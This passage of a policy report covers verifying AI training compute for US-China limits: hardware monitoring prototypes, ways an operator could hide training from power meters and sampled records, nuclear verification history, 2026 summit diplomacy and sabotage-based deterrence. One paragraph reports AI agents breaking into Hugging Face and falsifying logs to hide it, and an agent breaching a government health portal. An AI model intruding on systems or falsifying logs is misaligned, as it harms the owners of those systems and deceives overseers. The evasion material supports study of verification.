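The attacks would fill a gap. According to a status review by Amodo, which Lucid cites, nobody had started attacking recomputation systems to find their weaknesses. Amodo found good progress on algorithms but much less on turning them into usable systems. It rated the security of recomputation servers, the installation of taps and physical audits as "not on track".

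### Other prototypes

An operator can fake power readings that pass through its own software. *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, a project approved by the funding site Manifund, aims to replace them with measurements from separate sensors. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) estimates how busy a chip is from how long set tasks take and how its memory behaves, for cases where the monitor can trust neither the chip nor the computer around it.

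*Fides*, an open-source test bed that exists only as software, simulates a machine that hides one training step among periods of ordinary model use. Checking a random sample of the machine's records catches it about 46% of the time in any one period and more than 99.7% of the time over ten periods. The simulation shows that the sampling mathematics works, but its records are artificial, so it reveals little about how well a real operator could disguise training.

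Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, the secure processors that would sit beside AI chips, seem to be mainly at the design stage. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes versions for new and existing chips and gives, as an example, a design for counting FLOP across many chips. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* is also only a design, which MIRI published so that others can look for flaws before anyone builds it.

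The UK AI Security Institute took part in a working demonstration with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, explains that the participants inspected code together and ran it on private data from several organisations, without revealing the data to one another. He thinks companies and regulators could use this approach at scale today. But the approach relies on confidential computing, which he does not expect to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. The demonstration also examined data rather than the use of chips, so it is closest to the last step of a verification scheme, when both sides bring their secrets to a neutral data centre.

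### From 16 chips to 100,000

Lucid's test site has 16 H100s, the most a site could have without monitoring under the MIRI draft treaty. If all 16 worked on one job for the full 18 months at 40% of peak, they would perform about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a third of what the treaty would allow. The table compares the site with one of 100,000 H100s. It assumes that each server has one monitoring device, which breaks down once every five years on average.

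| | Lucid's test site | Site with 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-chip servers | 2 | 12,500 |
| Computation in 30 days | 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Computation that a 10% error could hide in 30 days | 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Breakdowns of monitoring devices | One every two and a half years | About seven a day |

A 10% error is unimportant at the small site, but if the meters at the large one consistently read too low, an operator could hide a training run as big as the EU's legal threshold every month. The breakdowns would also force inspectors to work out every day whether seven devices had failed or someone had tampered with them.

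Lucid says that nobody has solved how to scale to 100,000 chips, and that the hardest parts are the number of devices and making sure people have installed them correctly. Two servers also cannot reproduce the traffic of thousands of chips training one model.

If the institute's team forges a signed statement on one server, the same method will probably work on every server of that type, including those at large sites. If the team fails to break either of the two servers in 18 months, that would be weaker evidence about the security of large sites, because a government would have more money and time, and perhaps help from the chip's manufacturer.

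One suggestion is that public computing centres provide realistic data by publishing readings from their own training runs, labelled with what the chips were doing. Switzerland's Alps cluster, which has more than 10,000 Nvidia chips and trains an open model, could go first. Its operators have no reason to hide anything, so the data would show what honest training looks like at scale but not how a cheat would disguise training.

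### A field of about fifty people

The Institute for Progress reported in August 2026 that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide were working on technical AI verification. The count depends on who is included. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers that May, but they discussed the wider question of how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems.

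Test hardware is also scarce. A single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a full rack more than $3 million, while an ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions. The institute also found that no organisation was responsible for ensuring the technology would be ready if governments needed it soon.

It proposes an AI Verification Consortium led by industry and CAISI, the US testing body. The consortium would decide which claims most need checking, give grants and persuade AI companies to lend hardware that researchers could take apart and break. It would also run prize competitions. Simple ones would reward solutions to well-defined problems, such as recognising training from power readings that someone has tampered with. An earlier series of industry-funded prizes, worth over $4 million, made certain cryptographic proofs between 2.3 and 11.3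 times faster on average.

A larger contest would have teams make mock agreements. Each team, perhaps from an AI company or a national AI institute, would control a cluster of less than one megawatt, enough for several hundred H100s. The teams might agree to run finished models but not to train new ones. They could win prizes for breaking the agreement undetected or for proving that another team had broken it. The institute admits that the contestants could not match the best state intelligence services. Even so, the clusters could be far larger than Lucid's, and teams would have a reason to try hard both to cheat and to catch cheating.

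The last step would be a fully verifiable data centre, probably after several smaller pilots. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* outlines how such a site might work. Its chips and servers would sign statements about the software they were running, and outsiders could view footage from tamper-evident security cameras. The Institute for Progress proposes keeping this site separate from one built to protect model weights from theft, because monitoring equipment can give spies another way in.

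The institute wants the US government involved from the start, mainly because it doubts that rival companies would otherwise cooperate closely. It concedes that this could make foreign governments trust the equipment less, but thinks speed matters more. The time saved could be lost if Chinese engineers later refused to accept the devices and both countries had to design new ones.

As of early December 2026, there is no known announcement of funding for the consortium, its prizes or its data centre. Some money could come from existing budgets. The National Science Foundation has set aside $1.5 billion over ten years for X-Labs, a programme that supports technical work too difficult for ordinary university or industry laboratories. The institute thinks verification would qualify. Lucid and others are developing the idea of a contest with mock agreements.

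### What the nuclear experiments tested

The institute also wants DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to run a programme modelled on Project Vela. Vela developed seismic instruments to detect underground nuclear explosions, and ground stations and satellites to detect those at high altitude or in space. The agency, then called ARPA, started work on it in 1959, before the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty existed, although the institute describes Vela as a project to verify that treaty.

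To learn how well a country might hide a nuclear test, US scientists set off a nuclear explosion in a Mississippi salt dome in 1964, and two years later they set off a smaller one in the cavity it had left. The cavity made the seismic signal about 70 times weaker than it would otherwise have been.

The first Vela satellites went into orbit in October 1963, a week after the Partial Test Ban Treaty took effect. They helped monitor the ban on nuclear explosions in space, and later Vela satellites could also detect explosions in the atmosphere. The treaty did not ban underground tests, partly because seismologists could not reliably distinguish small ones from earthquakes without inspections.

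The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 dealt with the narrower problem of measuring the size of underground nuclear tests. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty limiting these tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it, largely because American officials doubted they could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and in September American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The American method was to bury a cable near the bomb and calculate the size of the explosion from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. The two governments signed new verification rules in June 1990, and the treaty came into force that December.

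Amodo's and Lucid's work resembles a very small, early version of Project Vela. No one has publicly announced plans for an AI counterpart to the Joint Verification Experiment. In such an experiment, an American and a Chinese laboratory might each carry out a training run of known size while engineers from the other country measured it with their own power meters and network taps. The laboratories could retrain an old model whose code and data were already public, so neither would have to reveal secrets.

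## Would the United States, China and others agree?

American and Soviet scientists could measure each other's nuclear tests in 1988 because their governments had decided to let them in. The United States and China would have to make a similar decision about their data centres. Each would consider whether it wanted any limits, and how much it would reveal by proving that it complied.

### Why arms control is rare

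Two rivals that both build up their arms often end up poorer and no safer, so an agreement to build less should suit both. Yet history contains few such agreements. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the main obstacle is monitoring. Each side needs enough access to be sure that the other complies, but the same access can show where the other is weak. An agreement is possible only if:

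access needed to confirm compliance ≤ access the inspected side can safely allow

One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, where American intelligence used the UN weapons inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. Iraqi complaints about spying were therefore more than an excuse.

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe extended the argument in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). They argue that inspectors need more access when a technology's military uses are hard to distinguish from its civilian ones, and that this access exposes more secrets when the technology is deeply integrated into industry. Missile silos are easy to inspect on both counts, because they are large, fixed and visible to satellites. A fermenter is hard to inspect, because it can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may hold valuable processes unrelated to weapons. The Biological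 Weapons Convention still has no standing inspection system, partly because of these problems and partly because of disputes over biodefence and export controls.

Daley's War on the Rocks article puts large AI clusters between missile silos and fermenters. A cluster's building, power supply and cooling are visible, but the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A monitor checking how the chips are used could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work.

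Some of the tools described earlier would help meet this condition. Power sensors that detect training reduce the access inspectors need, while hashes and neutral data centres increase the access a host can safely allow. Daley wants the inspected party to be able to verify what monitors collected, kept and passed on, but considers it a conjecture that this could work against a hostile state.

He also points out that better AI analysis would help inspectors both spot a forbidden run in limited data and work out things the host never meant to reveal. For example, they might infer the timing of a laboratory's next model by combining chip reports with satellite images and data on hiring and power use. Since inspectors could store the data and analyse it again years later, the host would also have to consider what future AI systems could learn from it. Inspectors might then need less access, but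 the host could safely allow less too, so the access it allowed might never be enough.

Closer ties between AI companies and the armed forces would make agreement harder. In June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum that tells agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Companies that want government work therefore have a reason to accept military uses. If they do, inspectors may find it harder to see a company's commercial work without also seeing its military work.

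### How much certainty is enough

Engineers can settle little of this, as the failed negotiations over nuclear tests in 1963 show. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Inspectors would have visited the sites of some tremors that seismologists could not identify. Daley stresses that neither number came from a technical expert. Each was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could accept. Two years earlier, American negotiators had asked for as many as 20 inspections, and better seismology explains only part of the drop.

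If the Soviet Union had 50 unexplained tremors a year, five of them nuclear tests, and inspectors picked sites at random, three visits would have had a 28% chance of finding at least one test and seven visits a 55% chance. If only one tremor were a test, the chances would fall to 6% and 14%. Inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but they could not have been certain with either number of visits. The United States could have accepted three visits or rejected even seven, depending on how much harm it thought one hidden test would do.

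Governments would face the same kind of choice over data centres. A 10% error in the power readings at a site with 100,000 H100s could hide about 10^25 FLOP of training a month. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, an operator would need ten months to hide one forbidden run. Under MIRI's cap of 10^24, it could hide ten runs of 10^24 FLOP every month. Even if engineers reduce the error, politicians would have to decide how much hidden training to risk.

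Domestic politics would probably increase the demands for inspections. Daley expects opponents of an agreement to point to any remaining doubt and ask for another inspection. Each extra inspection would then give opponents in the other country a new reason to complain about spying.

### Would the leader want limits?

All of this assumes that both governments want an agreement. Daley thinks advance warning of each other's training runs would appeal to them if neither expected a temporary lead to become permanent. A country that was behind would welcome the warning, but one that expected its lead to give it a lasting advantage would have little reason to join, because it would lose something by sharing information.

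Trump described the American position in September, saying "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more, while 80,000 Hours puts it at about six months. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If he is right, each side may still hope to come out ahead, which would make joint limits harder to agree on.

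In May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China were discussing guardrails for the most powerful models, and that he did not think the talks would be happening if China were ahead (The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He wanted to write American practices and values into the rules and then spread them to the world. Bessent sees the lead differently from Trump, but their views are compatible, because a leading country can be happy to discuss rules it writes and still refuse monitoring that could endanger its lead.

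### Three summits and a dialogue

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the first meeting, in Beijing, covers Boeing aircraft, soybeans, beef, rare earths and two new boards for trade and investment, but not AI. According to the news site NOTUS, Bessent told CNBC at the time that the two countries would set up a protocol for AI safety, including who gets to use the technology.

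Officials from the two countries held talks on AI shortly before the second summit, in Washington in late September (China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)). At the summit, the leaders established a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American and Chinese announcements are almost the same, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" (both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

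Neither leader offered to slow down. Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Before the meeting, he had written that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. Xi did not confirm this in public. He said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*.

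On the eve of the third summit, Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* adds that he planned to advance the talks in Shenzhen.

The leaders met there on 19 November, the day the new American rule on remote access to chips took effect. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that they agreed to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship. The Chinese summary also included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, but neither side announced a breakthrough.

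The most specific result was an agreement between Trump and Xi, as described by Bessent, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI and that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). No written statement from the talks mentions the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Joe Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement covers much more, but Bessent's account is the only source for its terms, and he did not explain how either side would check it.

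The leaders also disagreed openly about international rules. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he said the technology had some bad elements and needed watching. Xi called on the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that China's official account included no specific mechanism for this.

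None of the AI agreements the two governments have announced mentions training compute. The governments have not publicly discussed declaring large runs, counting chips or admitting inspectors. Chips have instead been a source of friction, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the November rule. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group said farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or chip controls, Ng reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

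Both governments had promised another round of the AI dialogue in November. As of early December there was no public report of a separate session, although the leaders and their ministers did discuss AI in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi plan to meet a fourth time at the G20 summit of large economies, which WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026) dates to 14 and 15 December. As host, the United States has chosen three priorities for the summit: less regulation, secure energy supplies, and innovation in AI and other new technologies (Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *G20* (2026)). Limits on training would fit poorly with the priorities on regulation and innovation.

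### What the incident channel could become

The channel agreed in September is the most practical result so far, but it is still mostly a plan. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and assign technical staff to run the channel.

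An AI agent that broke into computers in the other country would be an obvious case. In July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the Hugging Face site and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the two countries to concentrate on incidents that do serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

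The United States does not yet meet Triolo's first condition. Federal law has no general requirement to report AI incidents, and California usually allows 15 days to report them. If an American agent disrupted a Chinese power grid, Chinese officials might know about it before the US government did.

Cold War history gives some reason to think such a channel could grow. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, linked offices for exchanging messages about nuclear risks. The following year they agreed to use the centres to give at least 24 hours' notice of every long-range missile launch. An AI channel could also carry notices of large training runs. But satellites can easily detect a missile launch, so each side could check the other's notices on its own. A training run is much harder to detect from outside, so a notice would be less useful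 until the two countries had some way to verify it.

McGuire suspects that the September results are close to the most the relationship allows. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the realistic first goal is for each country to explain how it sees the risks and what it can do about them at home.

### The United Nations and two rival clubs

Countries other than the United States and China have much less influence over training because they have far fewer chips. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to the first report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Tanner and colleagues summarise. 80,000 Hours gives a larger American advantage, but its figure is for all AI computing power. An agreement between the two countries would cover about 90% of the computing power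 in these supercomputers, but they would still need help from the countries that make chips or rent them out.

The panel has 40 members from all the UN's regions, with Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as chairs. It argues that policymakers need scientific evidence, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. The chairs chose not to recommend policies because they thought recommendations would politicise the panel's work. So the panel's report could help governments agree on the facts, but it gives no advice on whether to limit training.

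The panel presented its report at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. All 193 member states had a seat. In consultations beforehand, governments' top priority was help building their own AI capacity, while most other groups put safety first. That does not suggest much demand from governments for a cap on training. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. A second meeting will take place in New York in May 2027, and the General Assembly has not yet provided for a third.

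China also wants a new organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. It would probably have its headquarters in Shanghai, and 29 countries had signed the agreement to establish it by July 2026. Chinese officials present it as a way for countries to cooperate on innovation. Xi told the 2026 World AI Conference that countries should share governance rules and technical standards, but no published plan gives the organisation a role in monitoring training runs.

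The United States has been recruiting for Pax Silica, its supply-chain group. Ten members, including Germany, the Netherlands and the European Union, joined at a meeting in June, bringing the total to 24. At the same meeting, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of growth through AI. The United States and China are competing for partners with offers of chips, technology and investment. If either asked its partners to accept limits on training, its offer would become less attractive unless the other did the same.

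### A voluntary accord at home

A few days after the Washington summit, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes four layers of control for companies that train and release frontier models:

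- The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities, poor alignment and unintended hacking, during training as well as after release.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
- An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the whole system.

Unlike most of the laws in force, the accord covers training. But it is voluntary and, as Mascellino describes it, concerns the companies' own controls rather than the amount of compute they use. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. According to the two-page text, governments may eventually turn its measures into law.

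The accord would be of limited use in negotiations with China. American officials could describe the controls to their Chinese counterparts as good practice, which is one purpose of the dialogue. But they could not promise that the companies would keep to them, and Chinese officials would have no right to see an auditor's findings. The companies did agree to meet regularly to set safety standards. They could use those meetings to discuss the coordinated slowdown that many of their employees asked the government in July to prepare for, though the accord, as reported, does not commit them to do so.

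### Threatening sabotage instead

Some strategists think rivals may restrain one another without any agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, describe "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. They argue that a country close to building superintelligence would endanger its rivals whether it kept control of the system or lost it. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, and a government that expected this would not try to race ahead. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the great powers are already in roughly this position.

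Sabotage could start with insiders or hackers who quietly spoil a training run. If that failed, a rival could launch a cyberattack on the data centre or its power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. To keep this from ending in war, the three want governments to make clear in advance how they would escalate, and to build large data centres away from cities. They also suggest AI-assisted inspections that would protect confidential information, so even this alternative to an agreement would work better with some of the same monitoring.

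Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney replied in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). They doubt that a government could see a rival's progress clearly enough or act on it fast enough, and they think an attack might only delay the rival's project. Jason Ross Arnold similarly argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a country watching its rival's data centres could miss an advance in algorithms. His objection grows stronger as the link between training compute and capability weakens. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect spies to fill some of the gap, but AI companies are under pressure to improve their security, which would leave spies with less to report.

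A rival might also have only about four days to notice a run of 10^26 FLOP at a site the size of New Carlisle, judge how dangerous it is and decide whether to attack. After training, the developer can copy the model elsewhere, and once it has done so, destroying the data centre will not destroy the model. Some of the chips are also in third countries, such as the United Arab Emirates or Malaysia, so a strike on an American or Chinese project could hit another country's territory.

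The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak in one basic respect, which is that MAIM can require a government to attack first. Mutual assured destruction keeps the peace because each side expects retaliation if it uses nuclear weapons first. A government following MAIM would have to attack if it believed its rival was close to superintelligence, possibly on poor evidence and against a country with nuclear weapons. The MIRI draft treaty also allows attacks on data centres, but only to enforce limits its members have already agreed. Without such limits, each government would decide for itself when a rival had gone too far.

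Quiet sabotage would carry less risk of war but might not deter anyone, because the target could mistake it for ordinary hardware failure. Such failures are common in large training runs. While training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or nearly eight a day, most of them from faulty hardware. A government could also mistake a hardware failure for sabotage and retaliate for an attack that never happened. The two governments could use the incident channel to ask about a suspicious failure, but that would help only if they were willing to believe the answer.
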